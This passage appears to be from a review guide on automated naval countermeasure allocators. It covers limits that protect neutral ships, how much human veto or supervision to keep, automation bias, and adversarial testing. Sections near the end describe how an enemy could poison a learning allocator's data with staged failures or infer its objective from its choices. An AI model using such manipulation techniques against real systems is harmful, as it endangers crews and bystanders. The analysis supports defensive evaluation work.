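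The missing term is the loss to every other user of the affected frequencies, and it's the least practical of these terms to add in full. A ship can track other ships, but satellite-navigation receivers don't transmit, so the allocator can't tell how many are nearby or what people are using them for. Any value of Hₖ for civil users would be mostly a guess.

Limits on the jammer are much more practical, since the ship controls its frequencies, direction, power and duration. US forces keep a joint restricted frequency list, which includes "taboo" frequencies that they must never deliberately jam, such as international distress channels. Software can check planned jamming against such a list almost instantly, and this check matters most for the untested responses of cognitive EW. Jamming can still spill into neighbouring frequencies, so engineers have to measure the spillover in trials.

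### What a reviewer should check

The supplier should provide a list of everyone the countermeasures could affect, with the information the allocator has about each and the way it treats them. A reasonable list might look like this:

| Affected party | How harm could reach it | What the allocator can know | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship in company | Diverted missile, or another ship's gun firing at a decoy | Position and settings, by data link | Weighted cost for missiles, hard limit on lines of fire |
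| Merchant ship in company | Diverted missile | Position, but perhaps no way to warn it quickly | Weighted cost with a high value |
| Neutral ship | Diverted missile | Radar position, perhaps no identity | Hard limit where another plan exists |
| Friendly aircraft | Gun or missile fired at a decoy, loss of radio or navigation | Position, if identification works | Hard limit on lines of fire and jamming time |
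| Friendly drones and radios | Jamming | Frequencies, if units have reported them | Protected frequencies and time limits |
| Airliners and small boats | Loss of navigation or distress calls | Some positions, little about their receivers | Prohibited frequencies and power limits |

An empty cell in the third column is a more serious problem than a debatable value in the fourth, because the system can't protect a party that isn't in its data, whatever weights or limits it uses.

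The reviewer then needs to see which protections are hard limits and which are only penalties that the allocator weighs against the benefits of a launch. A penalty may prevent a dangerous launch in a small raid but not in a large one. Suppose launching towards a friendly ship carries the earlier invented penalty of 5, and the launch has a benefit of 2 for each missile it diverts. The allocator holds back if the launch would divert two missiles, because the benefit is only 4, but launches if it would divert three, because the benefit is 6. A tester who tried only small raids would conclude that the software never launches towards friendly ships.

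Hard limits don't have that weakness, but they depend on how the designer defines them. Almost every launch carries some risk to neutral ships, so a rule that no plan may harm one requires the designer to choose a threshold. With a limit of 0.1 in the decoy example, position 1 is forbidden and position 2 is allowed. If the estimated chance of harm from position 2 is 0.04 but the true chance is 0.2, the allocator will still use it. Limits defined by quantities the ship measures, such as a bearing or a frequency, are less exposed to bad estimates.

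A limit that protects tracks labelled "friendly" also depends on correct identification, and would not have protected the jets that Gettysburg's crew had classed as unknown contacts. For decoys, the limit can cover unknown ships as well with only a modest drawback, because it restricts where the missile may go but still lets the crew defend the ship.

Finally, the allocator should face test scenarios with other people in them. The simplest method is to run every raid twice, once on an empty sea and once with friendly and neutral units nearby, and compare the recommendations. If they never differ, the allocator probably isn't accounting for anyone else. The second set of runs should include:

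- a merchant ship with no decoys, military radar or data link, which was Atlantic Conveyor's position;
- a neighbour with its gun in automatic mode;
- a false alarm, so that any harm comes with no benefit;
- a friendly aircraft that the ship's systems have wrongly labelled unknown;
- a drone and an airliner that depend on frequencies near those the jammer uses.

The simulation has to follow each missile until it hits something or falls into the sea, and score losses to everyone. The scoring in Gombolay and colleagues' decoy game, for example, omits hits on neighbouring ships. Detecting rare harms also takes many runs. If 300 independent runs produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

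### When holding back does more harm

These checks could make an allocator too cautious, and there is good evidence that excessive caution is dangerous. Three weeks before the loss of Atlantic Conveyor, an Exocet hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield, which had fired no chaff. The attack killed 20 people and injured 26, according to a 2017 Guardian report on the declassified inquiry, copied by News Sniffer. In 1987 the crew of USS Stark did not get permission to arm their chaff launchers until about 9:08 p.m., as the Iraqi pilot was firing his second missile, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

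Chaff has also worked without hurting anyone. The Royal Naval Association's *Missile attack misses British carriers* reports that on 30 May 1982 chaff deceived an Exocet, which fell into the sea between two British warships. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* reports that on the day Jarrett's gun hit Missouri, flares and chaff had confused the real missile, which crossed close behind the battleship before Gloucester shot it down.

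In the decoy example, suppose position 2 is unavailable. Launching a decoy to position 1 gives the merchant ship a 36% chance of being hit, but launching nothing loses the warship for certain. Holding back has the lower expected loss only if the merchant ship is valued at more than 25, two and a half times the value of the warship. A commander might reasonably set a value that high for a crowded ferry, but probably not for a cargo ship with a small crew.

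A reviewer should check how much each hard limit increases losses by running the same raids with the limit removed. A ban on jamming distress frequencies will probably make almost no difference. A ban on launching chaff anywhere near a merchant ship would have stopped most of the carrier group from using it on 25 May 1982, when thousands of people were aboard the carrier Hermes. The supplier should also say what the allocator does when every plan breaks a limit, since returning no plan would leave the ship undefended.

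## Deciding what the crew still decides

A navy that accepts an allocator still has to decide which choices to leave to the crew. It has four main options. Under decision support, the crew orders each action. Operator supervision covers two of the options. The software can announce an action and carry it out unless somebody vetoes it within a set time, or it can act immediately while somebody watches and can switch it off. Under full delegation, the crew sets objectives and limits before a raid and takes no part once it starts.

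### Time, checks and failures

In the invented raid described earlier, four missiles arrive together at 800 metres per second, and the ship has 12 seconds to choose. If the allocator takes 3 seconds to produce a plan, 9 seconds remain.

In nine seconds, an officer can order one plan covering all four missiles, but not four separate actions. That is too little time to redo the plan's matching of missiles to countermeasures, but the officer can check the information behind it: whether there really are four missiles, whether one might be a friendly aircraft, and whether a launch would send a missile towards a ship in company. If the officer is slow, nothing launches, and the easiest way to keep up is to approve without reading. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that the software has already narrowed the choice before the person sees it. An officer who sees one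 plan can accept or refuse it, but probably won't think of the plan the software ranked second.

The slower missile in the same example flies at 300 metres per second, which gives the crew 62 seconds, and having the crew order each action works well. The best arrangement can therefore depend on the missile.

A veto takes as long to use as an order, but with a veto the system launches if the officer does nothing. An officer who is busy on the radio therefore lets a bad launch through, whereas under decision support the same officer would have let a good one lapse. Each second of the veto window also delays the countermeasure by a second. A 5-second window puts the launch 8 seconds into the 12 seconds, while a 1-second window puts it at 4 seconds but leaves hardly anyone enough time to use the veto.

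An off switch adds no delay, because the software acts immediately. The supervisor judges its behaviour over several actions, looking for launches at empty sea or a stock of decoys that falls faster than the number of missiles can explain. But the supervisor learns of a fault from the mistakes it causes. For example, if the allocator launches a decoy every 4 seconds against a false alarm, and the supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice and stop it, three decoys are lost. People are also bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, quotes an Army general on the problem: "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

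Setting objectives and limits beforehand uses none of the 12 seconds and allows the most checking. Officers, engineers and lawyers can read the objective function, argue about the value of a merchant ship, and run the allocator through hundreds of simulated raids. They can't check in advance whether the real raid will resemble the ones they had in mind, and the arrangement fails when it doesn't.

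### How well people catch bad advice

The most encouraging evidence comes from a hospital labour ward, where Shah, Golen and colleagues (2016), in *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care*, studied how far nurses and doctors trusted and depended on software that advised them. Gombolay and colleagues, who also ran the decoy game, report that the software learned from more than 3,000 decisions about nurses, rooms and patients. Seven experienced nurses made these decisions during two and a half hours in a simulator of the ward, which covered 60 simulated hours. In the later trial, the 15 participants accepted 88.4% of the good recommendations and rejected 88.2% of the bad ones.

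So people who know their work can tell good advice from bad. But the participants did not have to decide within seconds, and they knew the ward well enough to judge a plan without the software's help.

Even their accuracy might not justify a veto. Let q be the share of the allocator's plans that are bad, c the share of bad plans that the reviewer catches, and r the share of good plans that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Let B be what the ship saves when the reviewer stops a bad plan, and G what it loses when the reviewer refuses a good one. Review helps only if

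q · c · B > (1 − q) · r · G.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of plans are bad and the officer is as accurate as the hospital staff. In 1,000 plans, the officer would stop 44 of the 50 bad ones but also refuse 110 of the 950 good ones. The review is then worthwhile only if B, the harm avoided by stopping a bad plan, is more than 2.5 times G, the harm done by refusing a good one. If only 1% of plans are bad, B has to be about 13 times G. A better allocator makes a veto harder to justify, unless its rare mistakes are disastrous. The size of G depends on what happens after a refusal. If the ship falls back on the second-best plan, G may be small, but if it does nothing, G could be the loss of the ship.

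The reviewer's accuracy probably also falls as the software improves, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more such errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 good plans in a row is therefore less likely than the hospital staff to catch a bad one.

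Kahn and colleagues' experiment is the closest recent test on a military task. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 young members of the public who had done the same task in 2022.

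The paper reports that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, and that both groups rejected right advice in about 45%. These percentages are based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which roughly match the number of all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong. The paper's regression covers only trials with wrong advice, and its predicted rates of following that advice are higher, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The 45% seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the right advice, so it's poor evidence that officers reject good advice half the time.

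An 8% error rate is fairly good, but the design favoured the cadets because they committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas an allocator shows its plan first. The experiment also covered only errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. An error of omission, in which the allocator fails to list a missile and the crew does nothing because it has no alarm, could be worse on a ship.

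Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when researchers told them the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they were told that testing was still under way. This matters for training because how a supplier describes an allocator to crews will affect how hard they check it.

It is unclear whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, says the bias grows as deadlines shorten. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the research as mixed, with some experiments finding more reliance under time pressure and others less. A navy would have to measure the effect with its own crews and deadlines.

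### Patriot in 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. According to The Register (2004), the British defence ministry blamed the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment and an inexperienced crew "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions".

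Commanders then had crews keep the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode that order was enough to make the system fire. Hawley thinks the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

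The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended more operator oversight, but its account also shows how hard the crews' job was. In 30 days Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The units wrongly engaged two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, which sounds like a good record. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counted the same two incidents as 18% of engagements and called that unacceptable. Operators see only the alarms, and when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a large share of those alarms will be false even if the classifier is very reliable.

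The crews' preparation made the problem worse. The board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing said that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let the skill of tracking other aircraft atrophy. Hawley, who had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, adds that the Army cut both training and the experience level of crews after the 1991 Gulf War, and that the Army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills".

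People usually cite Patriot as an argument against weak supervision, but the control set in advance also failed. Hawley learned from an engineer that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. The designers' choices made sense there, but the Army then used them in crowded airspace.

In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. That may overstate what Aegis could determine, but by the usual account its recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. A rule that a person must order every shot was in force, and it did not prevent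 the mistake.

Neither was an EW system. Both crews destroyed an aircraft directly, which a decoy or jammer used on the same track would probably not have done, so a reviewer can learn little about soft kill from the casualties. The operators also had difficulty identifying tracks, whereas an allocator takes the identity as given and works out the response. The two cases therefore don't show whether a crew can spot a bad assignment.

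Everything before the assignment carries over from Patriot to a countermeasure allocator. The allocator will get false tracks from the same kinds of sensors, in waters where most contacts are neutral. Its crew will spend long periods with nothing to do, and can forget which mode the system is in. Under stress, some of them will misread a correct display. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. Hawley says that missile engagements are often too short to get that approval, and that the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came.

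### Vetoes, responsibility and control in advance

An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief argued in 2026 that human review at machine speed is often a fiction. If reviewers redo the machine's work, there's little point in having the machine, and if they don't, they add delay without adding safety. In one of the examples, which involved no deadline, Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and hired Americans to enter their changes. The Americans often approved changes they didn't understand, and more time wouldn't have helped them.

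The same writer concedes that a quick sanity check can catch errors that a machine would make and a person would not. For example, an officer at sea might know from a radio call that a helicopter is on its way back. The dispute is therefore partly about information. An officer with only the allocator's data can't add much in 3 seconds or in 30, but one who knows something more may need only a moment. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines the Patriot shootdowns, Vincennes and two later airliner shootdowns. By Americans for Responsible Innovation's account, Bode and Watts want operators to understand how the system works, understand the situation, and be able to question the output, none of which a veto button provides.

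People often object that removing the veto would leave nobody responsible. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) lists diffuse responsibility and unclear attribution among the risks of higher autonomy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI picks targets or recommends lethal force.

The F/A-18 case shows what can happen when responsibility rests on a veto. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because enough evidence was available to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. Keeping a veto that hardly anyone could use gave the inquiry someone to blame, without giving that person much chance of preventing the mistake. A captain can instead be held responsible for putting the allocator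 in automatic mode, and an officer for approving the value assigned to a merchant ship. These decisions are harder to trace than a button press, so the system has to record who set what and when.

That is the argument for moving control to design, mode selection and limits. Kahn's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch better. The pilot still watches closely and remains responsible. In her view, testing, training and doctrine make that arrangement safe.

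The analogy is somewhat too favorable to an allocator. Catapult launches are much alike, and the Navy has done a great many. Missile raids vary, few crews have seen one, and the enemy wants the software to fail. Patriot's automatic mode also shows that control exercised in advance can be as nominal as a veto if nobody checks whether the old settings suit a new location.

Still, the case for control in advance is stronger for soft kill than for guns and missiles. Assigning countermeasures is mostly calculation, the typical mistake does less harm, and a navy can write many of the limits in terms of bearings and frequencies that the ship measures. On most ships, it would probably be sensible for the crew to order each action when the missile is slow enough and let the allocator act by itself when it isn't. The crew would keep the decisions that depend on knowing the surroundings, such as choosing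 the mode when the ship enters a busy strait, correcting a track they know is wrong, and blocking launches in one direction while a ferry passes. Most of those decisions come minutes before a raid. Annett and Giordano similarly would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission and risk, with people more involved where the risk is high.

In some raids, even this is too much involvement. Hawley, who is more sceptical of automation than he was 35 years ago, says that a large simultaneous missile attack clearly requires a high level of automation, and that operators who distrust the system can interfere so much that it doesn't work. The Defense Science Board also accepted that heavy missile attacks would need Patriot's automatic design.

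### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule but would have to notify Congress. US policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not set a minimum time.

Americans for Responsible Innovation explains its choice of five seconds in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. Studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars suggest that people need about three seconds to form even a basic picture of the situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds and then levels off. For an upper bound, the group cites research in which ten-second delays in position updates made soldiers worse at combat identification.

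The lower bound is reasonable, though drivers looking at a road may be a poor guide to officers looking at radar tracks. The upper bound rests on ten-second-old positions being out of date, which has little bearing on how long a person should think. The group's report also says that at ten seconds or less the distinction between manual and automatic becomes meaningless, as in the Tornado case, where the operator had less than ten. If that's right, a five-second delay can't achieve much. The group acknowledges that the delay is only a precondition and that it can't prove five seconds would have saved the Tornado.

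The proposal exempts time-critical defence against inbound weapons, such as systems that protect vehicles from anti-tank rockets within milliseconds and guns that shoot down incoming rockets and shells. The group argues that a fixed delay could prevent any defence in these cases because the engagement window is "a function of physics, not doctrine". Its other reason is that the target is a projectile already in flight, with nobody in it.

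A ship's allocator falls under the exemption on both counts, and a jammer or decoy isn't meant to kill anyone anyway. Time alone clearly justifies the exemption. Spending five seconds on each of four missiles would take 20 seconds, and the ship has only 12. Spending five seconds on the whole plan would fit, but would leave only 4 seconds after the allocator's 3.

The exemption's weak point is that a person or software must first decide that the target is an inbound weapon. Patriot had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and registered a false ballistic missile in place of the F/A-18. Read literally, the exemption would have covered both shootdowns, including the one that the group uses as its main example. It also depends only on what the defence is aimed at, although a diverted missile can hit a merchant ship full of people. An exempt system therefore needs earlier safeguards,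 in identification and in limits on where a missile may go.

The three-second figure is still useful on a ship for checking whether a system is labelled correctly. If a crew has less than three seconds to veto a launch, the navy should call the system fully delegated and hold it to the standard for fully delegated systems. The group doesn't apply the figure this way. It says that Aegis and Patriot preserve "supervisory windows in the low single-digit seconds", a range that includes times below the point at which it says judgement can begin.

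### Telling real supervision from nominal

Trial records and a conversation with operators will usually tell a reviewer more than the procedure manual. These questions separate the cases fairly well:

- What happened when the testers ran the same raids with the software alone and with the crew supervising? If the losses are the same, the crew made no difference in those raids. If they're higher with the crew, the veto is doing harm.
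- How many planted mistakes did the crew catch when mistakes were rare? With one bad plan in 50, it takes 1,000 plans to plant 20. If the crew catches 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 30% to 70%. Planting mistakes more often is cheaper, but it makes any crew look more alert than it will be at sea.
- How many good plans did the crew refuse, and what did the ship do next?
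- What does the operator know that the software doesn't? The answer should name a source, such as a voice circuit, a lookout or a flight schedule.
- How many seconds did the operator have in the fastest tenth of the raids, counting from when the plan appeared on the screen?
- Can the operator stop one launch, one jammer or one direction? Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode was that it was nearly all or nothing, and an operator who can only switch off the whole defence will hesitate to do it.
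- Does each control do the same thing in every mode? The reviewer should put this to an operator at the console, by pointing at a switch and asking what it would do now. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends consistent designs and clear warnings to existing users when an upgrade departs from them.
- How long had the operator been on watch when the test raid began? A crew that expected a raid within the hour has shown only that it can supervise for an hour.
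- Has anyone vetoed the system in an exercise, and how did their superiors react? If nobody ever has, the allocator may be excellent or the crew may have stopped looking, and the planted mistakes will show which.
- Who chose the current mode and limits, when did they last review them, and what would make them change them today?

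## Testing against an enemy who adapts

A crew can supervise an allocator only if it can at least roughly foresee what the software will do, but an enemy who can foresee the same thing will plan the next raid around it. A reviewer who reads that an allocator is "predictable" should ask who can predict it. A good design lets the crew know much more than the enemy about how the allocator will choose. An allocator that always takes the best plan from a fixed effectiveness table does badly here, because an enemy who obtains the table can work out every choice as easily as the crew can.

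### A game with two settings

The numbers in this game are invented. A jammer has two settings, X and Y, and the enemy's missile has two modes of attack. The enemy picks the mode before launch, and the ship can't tell the modes apart in time. The table gives the probability that each setting defeats each mode.

| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting X | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Setting Y | 0.4 | 0.8 |

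Suppose intelligence officers estimate that 60% of missiles come in mode 1. X then works 66% of the time and Y 56%, so an ordinary optimiser picks X for every missile. Once the enemy notices, it switches to mode 2, and the ship stops only 30% of the missiles. If the ship changes permanently to Y, the enemy goes back to mode 1 and the ship stops 40%.

If the allocator instead chooses at random, using X with probability q, it defeats mode 1 with probability 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) and mode 2 with probability 0.3q + 0.8(1 − q). These are equal at q = 0.4, where both come to 0.6. At any other q, one of the modes gets through more often, so 0.6 is the most the ship can guarantee. Knowing that the ship uses X 40% of the time doesn't help the enemy unless it can also find out which setting comes next.

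The mixture stops 60% of missiles whatever the enemy does, but it does worse than X whenever more than half of them come in mode 1. If the enemy only ever uses mode 1, perhaps because its missiles can't do anything else, X would stop 90%. A navy can also choose a rule between the two. Using X 70% of the time stops 75% of the missiles from an enemy that only uses mode 1, and 45% from an enemy that knows the rule. The right compromise depends on whether the enemy can watch the ship's choices and change its missiles between raids, which intelligence staff are better placed to judge than the software's supplier.

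Randomising helps only if the enemy has to commit to a mode before the missile can sense the ship's setting. If the missile could sense the setting and change mode in flight, the ship could do no better than always using Y, which would stop 40% of missiles. A ship that could identify the mode would answer mode 1 with X and mode 2 with Y, and would stop at least 80%. Even if its receiver were right only 70% of the time, the ship would stop 75% of missiles in mode 1 and 65% in mode 2, which is better than randomising. A navy will therefore probably gain more from improving identification than from improving how it randomises, though the enemy will try to fool the receiver too.

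### Randomness and the supervising crew

If the allocator always chooses X, a single Y alerts the officer that something has changed or gone wrong. Under the 40% mixture both settings are normal, so the officer may not notice for a while that a fault has stuck the software on X. A healthy allocator would choose X five times in a row about 1% of the time, so the officer needs to see roughly five choices before suspecting a fault. Many raids will have fewer than five missiles.

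One remedy is for the software to make its next ten random choices before any raid and display them on the console. The crew would then know what comes next, while the enemy would see each choice only after the ship had acted on it. The list would need the same protection as a code book. This remedy works only for simple choices like X or Y, because nobody can list in advance the whole plans that an allocator will draw up for future raids.

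For whole plans, the supplier can publish bounds on the randomness to the crew and to whoever approves the system. Useful bounds would state which choices may vary, how far a plan may fall below the best one, and which rules never vary. In the earlier example with jammer J and decoy D, the best plan saved 14.4 and the next two saved 11.4 and 11.0. If the bound is 3 points, the allocator may choose only between the top two plans. Using the runner-up one time in five would lower the average saving by 0.6. If the bound is 1 point, the allocator must always use the best plan. The officer can then check each plan against the bound and treat any plan outside it as a fault.

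Leaks of such bounds matter little if the designer assumed the enemy would know the mixture when setting it. Errors in the table carry over to the bound, so the true loss could be much larger than 3. The limits that protect friendly and neutral ships should not be randomized.

### What an opponent can learn from an optimiser

An observer can infer an optimiser's goals from its choices. Economists have long done this with shoppers and call it revealed preference. A shopper who could have afforded either of two baskets and chose the first must like it at least as well as the second. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) applied the idea to radars that adjust themselves. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), by Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy of Cornell University and Berry of Lockheed Martin, described both this attack and a defence against it.

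In their model an opponent repeatedly manoeuvres in front of the radar, and the radar answers each time by dividing limited resources as well as it can. The manoeuvre in round k works like a set of prices αₖ, and the radar's answer βₖ is the basket it buys. The opponent then looks for numbers uₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that, for every pair of rounds s and k,

uₛ ≤ uₖ + λₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ).

Here uₖ is the value the radar got in round k, and λₖ is what a slightly larger budget would have been worth to it. The inequality requires that any better answer from another round would have exceeded the radar's budget in round k. By Afriat's theorem, such numbers exist exactly when the answers are consistent with maximising some objective. The opponent usually finds many objectives that fit, and more rounds reduce the number.

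An enemy could use a simpler version of this against an allocator. Suppose the enemy knows the table in the J and D example, and knows that the ship values missile A at 10 and missile C at 4, but doesn't know the value it gives B. The ship uses D against A and J against B. By the earlier arithmetic, that plan is best only if B's value is at least 3.75, so the enemy learns a lower limit. A later raid in which the ship ignores a missile like B gives an upper limit. After several raids the enemy has a narrow range, and if B's value reflects the worth of a particular ship, the enemy has learned when the allocator will leave that ship undefended.

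This is harder in practice than on paper. The enemy has to see which countermeasure went where, know the table fairly well, and hope that nobody changes the values between raids. Raids are also an expensive way to learn how the system behaves. The simulated opponent in the radar study got 50 clean rounds, and a warship may not face 50 raids in its life. Cheap drones lower the cost, though, and an enemy who captures or steals the software can study it without any raids.

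The defence that Pattanayak and colleagues propose is for the radar to choose slightly worse answers on purpose. They define a margin M, which measures how far the radar's true objective is from failing the opponent's test. The radar then picks the answers that minimise its total loss of performance,

Σₖ [u(βₖ*) − u(βₖ)], subject to M(β) ≤ (1 − η) M(β*),

where β* are the best answers, u is the true objective and η runs from 0 (no hiding) to 1 (as much as possible). In their simulations a small loss bought a lot of concealment. How small depended on the objective, and one of the two they tried needed deviations about ten times smaller than the other.

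The result doesn't carry over easily to allocation. A radar can change its answer very slightly, but in the J and D example the smallest possible deviation from the best plan loses 3 points out of 14.4, about a fifth. Pattanayak and colleagues also assume that the opponent doesn't know about the masking, and they leave the case where it does to future work. The 0.6 in the two-setting game's mixture already allows for an enemy who knows the rule.

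### Provoked waste and false lessons

An opponent can exhaust a ship's decoys without knowing the objective. Testimony to the US Helsinki Commission, published by the Washington think tank FDD (2025), describes this happening on land. Russia changed its Shahed-type attack drones to get past Ukrainian jamming and mobile gun teams, so a larger share got through, and Ukraine had to use scarce surface-to-air missiles against them.

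An enemy can also exploit an allocator that has a fixed penalty for each launch. In an invented example, a decoy that works with probability 0.8 protects something worth 10, and each launch carries a penalty of 2. The allocator launches whenever the probability that the contact is real exceeds 2/8, or 0.25. An enemy who can make false contacts that look 30% likely to be real will draw a decoy each time, and six of them will empty a launcher that holds six. Raising the penalty as the stock falls protects the last decoys, but it can also stop the allocator from responding to a real attack. If the penalty for the last decoy is 6, the contact has to look more than 75% likely to be real, so the allocator won't launch against a genuine missile that looks only 60% likely. Where jamming works, it is a better response to doubtful contacts, but each use shows the enemy something about how the ship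 responds.

Systems that learn from their own engagements are also vulnerable to an enemy who corrupts the data they learn from. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, lists poisoned training data and spoofed sensors among the ways to attack military AI. It also warns that interference in complex systems is hard to tell from ordinary failure. Soft kill is especially exposed because it is hard to see whether a decoy worked, even when no one has tampered with the data.

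Suppose the allocator's entry for D against A is 0.8, from eight successes in ten trials, and the software updates the entry by counting the result of each engagement. In the earlier example, the best plan changes once that entry drops below 0.5. The enemy can cause this with seven staged failures, because 8 out of 17 is 0.47. If the entry had come from 80 successes in 100 trials, the enemy would need 61 staged failures. More evidence makes the entry harder to manipulate but also slower to reflect a real change. If the enemy really did modify the missile so that D never worked, the plan would not change until D had failed in 61 engagements.

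### What a regret bound promises

Papers on learning systems often come with a guarantee about regret, and a supplier may quote one. Regret measures how much worse a learner did than it could have done with hindsight. With fₙ(x) the loss from strategy x in round n, xₙ the strategy the learner actually used and x* the single strategy with the smallest total loss, the regret after N rounds is

R(N) = E[ Σₙ fₙ(xₙ) − Σₙ fₙ(x*) ],

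where E means the average over chance. In the two-setting game, say 60 missiles come in mode 1 and 40 in mode 2. X alone would have stopped 66 of them on average, Y alone 56, and the 40% mixture 60. The mixture's regret is therefore 6 missiles. A ship that knew every mode beforehand would have stopped 86, so against that standard the regret is 26.

*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses both standards. Static regret compares the learner with the best fixed strategy, and universal regret compares it with a strategy that can change every round. The learner is a radar trying to avoid jamming, the opposite role from a ship's countermeasures, but the mathematics of learning against an opponent is the same.

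Their simpler algorithm watches what the jammer did in each round, works out what every possible response would have cost, and shifts probability towards the cheaper ones. They prove that its static regret is at most

2√((σ² + 1) N log K),

where K is the number of available responses and σ² limits the error in the estimated costs. Because the bound grows with the square root of N, the regret per round shrinks towards zero. With two responses and no estimation error, it allows 167 after 10,000 rounds, under 2% per round. After ten rounds it allows 5.3, more than half of everything at stake. A radar that sends a thousand pulses a second reaches 10,000 rounds in ten seconds, but a ship choosing decoys may never get past the first ten.

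Their second algorithm, for universal regret, models the opponent by recording what the jammer did after each pattern of recent moves and using that record to predict its next move. The bound is the same expression with N multiplied by the number of possible recent histories. With two responses, two enemy modes and a memory of three rounds, there are 64 histories, so the bound is eight times as large. After 100 rounds the bound is 133, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 100.

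In a simulation where the jammer kept the same strategy, average regret after 10,000 rounds was below 0.001 for the opponent-modelling algorithm, about 0.1 for the simpler one, and near 0.7 for two standard learning methods. When the jammer changed its strategy, the simpler algorithm failed to keep the radar's signal clear, although its static guarantee still held. Low regret only means that no fixed choice would have done much better, and every fixed choice was poor against a changing jammer.

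The stronger guarantee also requires the jammer to follow a fixed rule based on recent moves. A machine with a built-in routine might do so, but an enemy whose engineers study the last raid and rewrite the routine would not.

Calculating static regret also means assuming that the enemy would have acted the same way if the learner had used a different strategy. Suppose the ship always uses X and the enemy has settled on mode 2. By the formula, the ship could have stopped 80% with Y instead of 30%. But if it had used Y, the enemy would have switched to mode 1 and the ship would have stopped 40%. A regret bound is useful for a system that makes thousands of quick choices against a machine, but for the choice of decoys in a raid, a reviewer should give it little weight and ask for test results.

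### How fast adaptation runs

Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied how the US Air Force updates the threat libraries on its aircraft in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2023). They asked the people who do each step how long it takes. In the best case, an urgent update for a single known threat took weeks or months. A change to the aircraft's flight software took nearly two years. They concluded that the whole cycle needs to take seconds to minutes against an advanced opponent in combat, though a year or more may be enough against a slow-changing opponent in peacetime.

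Most of that time isn't spent writing code. Collecting a signal takes a day at best and can take years, because the opponent has to switch the radar on while the right sensor is nearby. Compiling the intelligence on one radar or jammer takes about a month on average. Preparing the library change takes about six months, or a week in an emergency when the intelligence already exists. Loading the result onto the aircraft takes two or three days. Vedula and colleagues argue that automating any one step mostly moves the backlog to the next. When there's no time to make a needed change to the flight software, programmers sometimes put a workaround in the library that produces the right response but makes later updates harder.

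The figures date from 2021, come from interviews and concern aircraft, so they don't measure a navy's own process. Their order of magnitude is still useful, because the war in Ukraine has shown how fast an enemy can adapt.

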